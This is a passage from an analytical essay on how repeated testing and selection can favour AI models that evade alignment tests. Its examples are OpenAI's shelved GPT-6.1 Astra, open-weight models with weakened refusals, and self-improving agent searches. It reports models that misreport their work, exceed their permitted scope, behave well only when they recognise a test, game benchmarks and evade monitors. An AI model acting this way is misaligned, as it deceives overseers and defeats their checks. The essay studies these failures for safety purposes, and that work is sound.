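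A developer who keeps retrying until a model passes gets an aligned model only 18% of the time. If the problem is easy, 90% of the models that pass are aligned, but if it is hard, the developer retries until a misaligned model passes. The advantage over training on the test shrinks from 50% against 10% to 18% against 10%.

Any report that a model has passed should therefore include the number of earlier failures. This number matters for the same reason as the number of unpublished variants tested on a leaderboard. In this example, a pass is strong evidence on the first attempt but almost worthless on the sixth, even though the test and the result look the same.

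The reply concludes that a developer with a good test and money for several attempts should use them to learn which ideas are bad, drop those, and commit to the best one, instead of drawing from the same list until something passes. This is surely sensible, and it is closer to what companies do. The results of one test then also begin to shape the next model.

### What the next attempt inherits

Developers commonly do one of three things after an AI model fails a test, and whether later models inherit anything from the ones tested before them depends on that choice.

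The first is a *fresh run*, as in the March 2025 argument. The new model starts from random weights, so it inherits no weights from earlier models, whether they passed or failed.

The developer may instead *return to an earlier checkpoint* and repeat only the later part of training. This takes much less computing, because in many projects most of the computing goes into the early part, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. A retry is as good as a fresh run if the fault arose after the checkpoint. But each retry inherits everything the model had learned by then, so a fault that was already there will be in all of them, as a mutation early in the growth of one of Luria and Delbrück's cultures ended up in a great many bacteria. The figures for shared causes apply here too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the checkpoint already contains the fault, and that half of the attempts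 from a clean checkpoint succeed. Retrying from it until a model passes then gives an aligned model 18% of the time, even if each attempt uses a new idea.

The third and cheapest choice is *further training of the failed model* until it passes. This training adjusts the model's existing weights in response to the faults that the test found, so any faults the test missed go uncorrected. After several such repairs, the model may have fewer faults, but most of those left will be ones the test can't detect. There is still only one model, so an undetected fault can't spread by displacing competitors, as a resistant cell does.

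Further training isn't always the worst choice. Suppose it makes all 82 failed models in the original table pass, curing some of the 81 misaligned ones and teaching the rest to hide their misalignment. If it cures none, 10 of the 100 models are aligned. If it cures 40, half of the 100 are aligned, the same share as after discarding, without extra training runs. The developer can't distinguish the cured models from those hiding their misalignment by repeating the test, but it can with a second, independent test kept out of training. Even if training cured none of them, a model that passed the second test would have a 50% chance of being aligned.

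| Response to a failed test | What the next model inherits | Chance that a passing model is aligned, in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | No weights | 50% |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned before the checkpoint | 18% if the checkpoint is probably faulty, up to 50% if the later attempts are independent |
| Further training of the failed model | All weights, as the new training changes them | 10% if it only learns to pass, 50% if training cures about half of the misaligned models |

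The training recipe can also carry traits forward, as it may have done in OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o. One concession in the March 2025 argument is that developers don't really draw ideas at random. They choose new ideas based on how earlier ones scored, and they usually aim for the highest score they can get rather than just a pass. Ideas that passed therefore tend to be reused, even when every run starts from random weights.

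How much harm this does depends on why misaligned models pass. If they pass by luck, reusing ideas that have produced passing models helps. An idea that has produced one passing model has a 50% chance of being good, and the chance rises to 90% if a second model trained the same way also passes. But suppose that one bad idea in ten always produces misaligned models that the test can't detect, that the other nine never produce a passing model, and that the developer drops any idea after one failure. Models from good ideas fail a tenth of the time and models from the undetected bad ideas never fail, so the chance that a surviving idea is good is 47% after the second pass and 28% after the tenth.

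Ideas treated in this way meet the conditions for resistance-like dynamics because they differ, the survivors supply the next round, and the same test filters them each time. The process is much slower than in a treated tumour, though, because the test removes only a tenth of the good ideas in each round. The example also assumes that evasion is a stable property of an idea. In ordinary machine learning, developers who choose among models by a validation score sometimes end up with models that suit that score too well, but according to the March 2025 argument, this has been a much smaller problem than training on the score. That experience comes mostly from tasks such as recognising images, where a model has nothing to gain by looking better than it is.

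### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this on 28 September (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

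The model's two main faults were that it did not always report accurately what it had done and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Free Press Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

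The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on the second point. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test that the company built after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI credits changes at many stages, from the mix of text in pre-training to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The next version was worse at staying within scope, even though OpenAI would presumably have kept methods that had worked so well. Either a later change outweighed the earlier improvements, or those improvements were narrower than a score of 0% suggested.

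The fault may also have come with a trait that OpenAI wanted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before the task is finished. Jain said that it is hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. A reward for finishing tasks could plausibly strengthen both the persistence and the fault. In that case, discarding one model does little good unless the developer also changes the reward, because the next training run will produce the same combination.

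The tests worked as a filter. Unlike GPT-4o's sycophancy, these faults came to light before release, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of them. In the example with a 10% base rate, a failed test is much more informative than a passed one, since 81 of the 82 models that fail are misaligned.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Digital Trends describes the plan as continuing to refine the underlying model. If "base model" means the pre-trained model, as in OpenAI's account of its earlier updates, OpenAI is returning to an earlier checkpoint. If it instead continues from the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, it is further training a failed model. The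 reports are compatible with either reading.

The root cause matters a great deal under the first reading. If the deception and the overreach came from the rewards used late in training, retraining the base model with better rewards would avoid them. If they came from something the base model learned from its text, every later GPT-6 model would inherit the tendency, and reinforcement learning would have to suppress it each time. If the new rewards cover the same kinds of situation as the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a better score on those tests will be weaker evidence than the original failure was. The best evidence would come from tests of scope and honesty that OpenAI had kept out of training.

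Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. For part of that time the company had stopped training its most capable systems, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg does not report which base model GPT-6.2 uses. Seven weeks, including a pause, is little time to train a new one from scratch, so GPT-6.2 probably shares its base with GPT-6.1, unless a separate run was already under way.

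OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. That resembles the inaccurate reporting for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Because the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. It also doesn't show whether the habit came from the base model, a reused training recipe, or a pressure common to all such training, such as a reward for appearing to have finished the job.

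A model that recognises a test can pass it falsely by behaving well only while the test lasts, and the same card reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. On that reading, the likelihood ratio in the odds formula would be falling while the pass rate stayed the same. The scores are equally consistent with the two models being about as well aligned as each other, and OpenAI chose to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

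## Fine-tuned copies of openly released models

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within a day, and could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, because it had never published the weights of either model. Other developers publish theirs, including Meta (Llama) and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen). Anyone can download such an *open-weight* model, run it, change it and publish the result. The original developer then has no control over what others do with it, as a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out. The developer also cannot take the model back, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly on the web".

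### From one release to a family

Most people who publish altered models do so on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it takes over the other's weights before further training or conversion. Sharing a design or some code is not enough. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, sorted the derived models they found in February 2026 into four kinds:

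| Kind of derivative | What its maker does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the parent's weights alone | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Trains the parent's weights on new data | 243,502 |
| Quantized model | Stores the weights less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller computer | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combines the weights of several parents | 14,455 |

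Some derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, but their descendants extended the family tree to five generations. Some other families in the paper had lines of nearly 40 generations.

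Laufer and colleagues built family trees for all of Hugging Face, which then held 1.86 million models. They linked models using an optional label in which uploaders can name the parent model. The trees therefore miss any model whose maker didn't name its parent, and two sizes of Qwen that Alibaba released together appear as unrelated.

### Siblings more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues then asked how much related models resemble each other. They used each model's metadata, a short structured record of its task, licence, languages and other labels, as a stand-in for DNA. They scored each pair of models by how much their terms overlapped, giving rare terms more weight than common ones.

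Related models were much more alike than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent, and random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has 100 labels and each child changes 10 of them at random. Each child then shares 90 labels with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they have changed mostly different labels. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if they tend to change the same labels in the same way.

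So the changes have a direction, unlike the mutations in Luria and Delbrück's bacteria. The traits that Laufer and colleagues followed from parent to child changed like this:

| Trait | Usual direction of change | How often or how much |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to open-source ones | Differs in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs |
| Languages | From many to a few, above all English | Marked fall in the number of languages listed |
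| Documentation | Shorter and more often automatic | The parent's is about twice as long |
| Task | From basic text processing to generating text, then to classifying | Differs in 23% of pairs |

A single ranking of licences from "early" to "late" accounts for 84% of licence changes. If changes went equally often in both directions, no ranking could account for much more than half. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms too, but developers most often replace it with licences that have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

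These are changes in what people write about a model, which may differ from changes in how it behaves. The descriptions of about 30% of derivative models contain phrases such as "automatically generated", so fine-tuning software probably adds some of the same labels to every child, which alone would make siblings look alike.

The drift also isn't evidence of selection, because in the Price equation it counts as change within a line. Selection would appear as models with open-source licences having more children than models with restrictive ones, and counting the changes between parents and children doesn't measure that.

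### How often a derivative replaces its parent

Wei and colleagues came closer to measuring selection. Their records cover 2.56 million models, of which 685,139 have a known relative. About 624,000 of those are derivatives, and fewer than one in twenty derivatives (29,286) have a recorded descendant. Some of the rest are too new to have any.

For each of the 29,286, they counted the models that appeared in the following 90 days. X is the number built on the derivative alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. The derivative's score is

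(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

A score of 1 means everyone has moved to the derivative, and −1 means everyone still builds on the parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. Scores above zero were typical only among derivatives with about 150 or more children.

The same calculation on the cell counts in the tumour example gives the resistant cells a score of almost −1 before treatment, −0.82 after the second dose and 0.98 after the third. Such reversals are not common on Hugging Face. A derivative with a low score hasn't necessarily failed. One with 10 children in 90 days may be spreading quickly, but it scores −0.94 if its famous parent has 300.

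Some traits rarely appear in a fine-tuned model unless its parent had them. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, reused the data of Laufer and colleagues to study the ability to work with images as well as text. Of 22,928 recorded cases in which someone fine-tuned a text-only model, 50 (0.2%) produced a model that handles images. When the parent could already handle images, 66% of the children were listed as having the ability too. Nearly half of this second group descended directly from three parents. Biologists call this a founder effect, where a trait is common because a few early ancestors happened to carry it. Few hobbyists add image handling to a text model, as would be expected, because it takes extra components and a great deal of data and is harder than removing a habit.

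### Versions with weakened refusals

Developers usually train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. Other people then publish versions in which those refusals are weaker. Researchers have counted these versions at least three times:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each.
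- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories (the folders in which models are published) from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025. Their recorded downloads came to 43.1 million.
- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original versions and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, without download totals.

Lin and colleagues' average implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total, so the result depends heavily on what one counts. Sokhansanj searched for words that uploaders use, including "roleplay", which will have caught some models meant for fiction. 10a Labs had another AI model sort its candidates, and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

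The versions behave differently. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied 80% of the time and the ordinary ones 19%.

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories made up only about 0.4% of the more than two million on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not far above the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He also warns that downloads can overcount users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day downloads it each day. For 837 of the repositories, there were no download figures.

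### Do restrictions raise the demand?

A strict parent model could help its altered versions, as a drug helps resistant cells, if users who meet a refusal look for a version that doesn't refuse. This is a natural guess, and there is at least one related case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators found that the guardrails of leading closed models blocked some of their analysis because it looked like an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that they used open-weight models in the investigation. The restriction led them to use other models, but CBS News doesn't say that those models were versions with weakened refusals.

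Better evidence would come from comparing two open-weight parent models of similar size, ability and popularity, one of which refuses more often. If restrictions drive demand for altered versions, those versions should make up a larger share of the stricter model's derivatives and of its family's downloads. An even better test would follow one family in which the developer tightened the refusals between two releases and changed little else. None of the three counts compares parents by how often they refuse.

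Popularity alone does not seem to explain which models people alter to weaken refusals. If it did, altered versions would make up about the same share of every family. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of 10a Labs' collection, but Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research (2026) quotes. By this rough check, a Llama derivative is more than four times as likely as a Qwen derivative to have weakened refusals.

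Stricter refusals in Llama could explain this, but so could its age. Llama was the usual starting point for hobbyists in 2023 and 2024, when the practice became common. Many older models also have no stated parent, which makes the Llama family look smaller than it is. In 10a Labs' data, models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is widely used, which again suggests that popularity is the explanation.

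The number of versions also depends on how easy they are to make. In late 2025 it became much easier, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Demand probably didn't quadruple in the same weeks. Difficulty can also hide demand. Altered versions of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of Sokhansanj's collection even though Microsoft kept releasing new Phi models, and he suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. If he is right, a strict model can still have few altered versions.

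Even if strict parent models do raise demand for altered versions, the effect should level off. A drug reaches nearly every cell in a tumour, and the resistant share can approach 100%, but a refusal affects only users whose requests the model refuses. If those requests are 2% of all use, for example, the altered version has an advantage in that 2% and must compete with the original on quality in the rest. That advantage can make it common for refused requests, but not across the whole model family.

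### Specialised tools with few users

A less dramatic reading is that most derivatives are specialised tools that hardly anyone uses. The drift towards single languages and narrower tasks supports this, as do the download figures. At the end of July 2026, Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models. Of these, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. These figures come from Hugging Face's summer report, as cited in a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Hugging Face's spring report (2026) had put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. New uploads can't explain so large a jump in a few months, so the two reports presumably count differently. In both, a tiny minority of models accounts for nearly all downloads.

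A model with few downloads can still be useful, as Hugging Face also stresses, since one made for a single language or laboratory may have a few dedicated users. But the number of variants is weak evidence of selection, because a model that nobody downloads will have no descendants, whatever its traits.

Versions with weakened refusals follow the same pattern. Five accounts supply 61% of their recorded downloads. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs built on them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 of these as openly malicious and the others as ambiguous, meaning they could serve harmless or harmful ends. These numbers are small compared with 2.96 million models.

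The reading is right about the typical derivative, but it doesn't settle what matters about a rare one. The few resistant cells in the tumour example decided the outcome only because the drug killed nearly all the others, whereas models on Hugging Face don't have to disappear.

### When the original stays available

Fine-tuned models resemble tumours on three of the five questions. There are very many variants. Inheritance is even more faithful than in cells, because computers copy files without errors. Selection also acts on a proxy, since people mostly choose a model by its name, its ranking and a description that gets shorter with each generation.

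Fine-tuned copies of openly released models differ from tumour cells in two ways. First, people make the changes on purpose. Someone who wants a model that refuses less can train one, whereas a tumour in effect depends on resistance arising by accident. Second, no single filter acts on the copies again and again. One user wants good Japanese and another wants a model that fits on a laptop, so they keep different variants.

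Hugging Face could act as a repeated filter if it regularly removed versions with weakened refusals. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of such versions carried a label marking them as unsuitable for all audiences, so the filter is currently weak. A stronger filter would mainly affect originals that are easy to identify, but each original has on average 2.4 repackaged copies, often under other accounts. 10a Labs concludes that taking down an original barely reduces the supply. One account with 936 repackaged copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain available elsewhere.

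This resembles resistance, but the copies survive because of where they are, like cancer cells in the brain that a drug barely reaches. Their weights are no different from those of the copies that disappeared. A heritable trait would matter if removal depended on how uploaders describe their models. Plainly described versions would then be removed first, and vaguely described ones would make up a growing share of the rest.

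Lewontin's point that selection doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources applies to openly released models. A version can gain share just by having more descendants, without any other version disappearing. Popular families already grow this way. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026) describes a cycle in which more derivatives attract more users, who make more derivatives. Qwen gained between 180 and 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes. But growth alone rarely removes the alternatives, because anyone on Hugging Face who dislikes what a family has become can go back to the original and start again from it.

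Because an open release can't be revoked, the model's faults stay available too. If Meta found a dangerous fault in a published Llama model, it could publish a corrected one, but it couldn't replace the copies on other people's computers or repair the models that others had built from them. Tests that a developer runs after a release can filter only its future releases.

For a trait like weakened refusals, a version's share of the family therefore matters less than whether such a version exists at all, because one permanent copy is enough for anyone who wants it. Goldie and Coldman asked the same question about resistant cells. The 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found come to roughly one for every 200 derivatives in Wei and colleagues' records. If each derivative independently had a 0.5% chance of being such a version, the chance of having none would be 61% for a parent with 100 derivatives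 and 0.7% for a parent with 1,000. Since people choose popular parents deliberately, the real chance that a well-known model has none is probably lower still.

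## Automated systems that keep the best of many variants

The family trees of models on Hugging Face don't behave like treated tumours, largely because no single filter acts on all the models. Some researchers, however, have written software that applies a single filter to every variant. It produces many variants, scores them on the same test, makes the next variants mostly from the high scorers, and repeats this with little or no human involvement. If resistance-like dynamics occur anywhere in AI development, they should occur in these systems.

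### Overwriting the weakest models

Training depends on settings that gradient descent doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can spoil a whole run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, searched for good settings by training 10 to 80 models side by side. One version of their method works like this:

1. Each model trains by gradient descent for a while with its own settings.
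2. The software ranks the models by a score, such as the points each earns in a video game.
3. It overwrites every model in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random model from the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

Population based training raised the average score on four Atari games to 181% of a human's, from 147% when the same number of models were trained separately. Li, Dalibard and colleagues later built a general version and used it to train a model that generates speech (*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, 2019).

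The third step copies all of a model's weights, as a dividing cell copies its DNA. In the two runs whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every final model descended from a single initial one. This can happen quickly. Suppose there are 40 models, and one model and its descendants always score highest. Each round replaces eight models with copies from the top eight, so each top model gains one copy on average. The family grows from one model to two, four and eight, and then by eight per round until it includes all 40. That takes seven or eight rounds, and the Atari runs were long enough for at least 25.

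Everything else in the winner's weights spreads too, which biologists call hitchhiking when it happens to genes. But hitchhiking alone doesn't make faults more common on average. Suppose that early in the run one of the 40 models picks up a fault that has no effect on its score. Each model is equally likely to become the common ancestor, so the fault has a 2.5% chance of spreading to all the models and otherwise disappears. Only a fault that raises the score has a better chance, just as a resistance mutation is more likely to spread during drug treatment.

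Jaderberg and colleagues guarded against misleading scores by selecting on one measure and reporting another. For English-to-German translation, the method gained 0.52 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on the sentences used for selection. On a separate test set, the gain was 0.35 points, about a third smaller. For generated images, they selected with a small scoring network and reported the field's standard score, and the whole gain carried over.

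### An archive of self-rewriting programs

Population-based training changes its settings at random, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model decides what to change. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of requiring a proof.

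The variants are *coding agents*, programs that use a language model to fix or write software. The language model's weights never change. What varies is the code around it, which includes its instructions, its tools for viewing and editing files, and the order in which it works. The search starts from one simple agent and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
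2. A separate language model reads records of tasks the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents then get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the software discards it.

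A low score alone doesn't remove a child. It only lowers the chance of becoming a parent. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so its chance is nearly the same. A resistant cell faces no such penalty for having many descendants.

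The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the search, scoring Polyglot on the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
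|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always start from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always use the first agent to write the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always start from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive helped partly because good agents sometimes descended from lower-scoring ones. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two children that scored below their parents, and a search that kept only the current best would have abandoned the line there.

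The two Polyglot results for the full version come from the same agent, which scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used for selection and 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the whole benchmark. The whole benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on unseen tasks was even smaller.

The agents had mixed results on benchmarks that their searches hadn't used. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score and almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the first agent. This second result suggests that much of what the search finds is specific to its test, though Zhang and colleagues take both gains as evidence of general skill.

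In another experiment with a different goal, some agents raised their score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify bad behaviour over generations. They report no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents, but they compared versions of the search only on coding scores.

Later systems change how the search picks parents or who controls it. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure taken over a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and all its descendants. In Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. In the original system, agents cannot edit the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents. A designer who wants a filter to stay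 in place has a reason to keep that restriction.

### Automated alignment researchers

Researchers can use the same kind of search to look for safer models instead of better programmers. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used similar agents to find ways of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

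For each fault, the main experiment used a small openly released model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the following cycle in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. The agent reads the survey, a leaderboard of earlier methods and a shared forum with their code.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
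3. Another copy of Claude checks that the code follows the rules, for example that it contains no benchmark data.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result.

Here, the training method varies. Each method starts from the same original model, so a fault in one trained model's weights can't pass to the next. Code and ideas can still be passed on, much as the training recipe may have carried traits between versions of GPT-4o.

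The score covers three to five safety benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the software calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It then takes the geometric mean by multiplying the shares and taking the root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The software also disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

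The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

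This comparison favours the agents, because the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts per fault. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be too high, as with variants on a leaderboard. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. Anthropic's summary gives a starker contrast for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The study's chart for that fault compares the average of the best automated methods with the average human idea, and the best human ideas did much better than 20%.

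### How the winning methods did on held-out tests

A *held-out* test is one that the search doesn't optimise for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

They then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. For the final check they therefore used Petri, which they had not used for selection. Petri is an open-source tool in which an AI holds simulated conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every fault and at almost every length of conversation, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

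In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to repair an early checkpoint of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But in this experiment the search optimised the Petri score, so the 65% isn't an independent check like the one in the main experiment. The search did reject methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test.

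Some agents also broke the rules. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded them. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which can raise the score by luck. In others, the agent had written training data that imitated a benchmark or had disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. But the agents, the code reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

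### Do searches for efficiency remove safety checks?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner selected for safety directly. Most automated searches select for completed tasks, so a safety check that slows an agent down counts against that agent. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that selection for efficiency removes safety tools unless the goal explicitly includes safety. Their survey covers agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or design.

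A resistance mutation may burden a cell when there is no drug to make it useful. Likewise, a safety check may slow an agent down without any benefit to its score unless the test rewards safety. Suppose that 1% of variants lack a check, that the check lowers an agent's score by 5%, and that variants multiply in proportion to their scores. The variants without the check then make up half the population after about 90 generations, or about 21 if the check lowers the score by 20%. The change could happen much faster if a language model writes the variants, because it might read that a check had blocked a task and delete the check.

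The evidence for this claim is limited. The survey relies on work by Shao and colleagues, who found that agents can develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience. According to the survey, that work covers only agents that update the text they draw on, such as stored memories, so it doesn't show that selection removes safety tools. In the survey's own experiment, all 40 attacks planted in Hermes, an openly available agent framework, persisted after the agent updated itself. This shows that an agent can carry harmful material forward, but not that competition between variants makes such material more common.

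In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a later and larger survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They call selection that leaves out safety a possible cause of drift, and explicitly don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. They cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on the web and in settings where the agent controls a body. Those experiments are evidence of drift within an agent, which the Price equation counts as change within variants rather than selection. To test for selection, researchers could run the same search twice, once with a safety requirement and once without, and count the checks that survive in each generation.

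### Which design choices limit resistance?

The three systems answer the five questions as follows:

| Question | Population-based training | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic's automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many variants? | 10 to 80 models | About 40 working agents by the end on SWE-bench | About 150 methods per fault, five in progress at once |
| Chance or steered? | Random settings, weights steered by gradient descent | Steered by a model that reads failed tasks | Steered by agents that read research and earlier scores |
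| Do survivors become parents? | Yes, through copied weights | Yes, through copied code | Partly, when an agent builds on a successful method |
| Trait or proxy? | Proxy: game points, translation or image scores | Proxy: programming tasks | Proxy: safety benchmarks |
| Same filter again? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for up to 48 hours |

All three therefore repeatedly filter variants with a proxy test, and the survivors supply at least part of the next round. Their populations are much smaller than a tumour's, so a one-in-a-million fault is unlikely to arise by chance. But when a language model writes the variants, it can tailor them to whatever the test rewards.

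Hiding the test makes it harder for agents to raise their score in the empty way described above. Zhang and colleagues found that agents did this more often when they could see the code that checked them, though the paper gives no rates. But a hidden test that is used to pick winners still favours whatever passes it, because a variant can pass a test it has never encountered, as with Luria and Delbrück's bacteria. Only a test that plays no part in the choice, like Petri in Anthropic's main experiment, can show what the selecting test missed.

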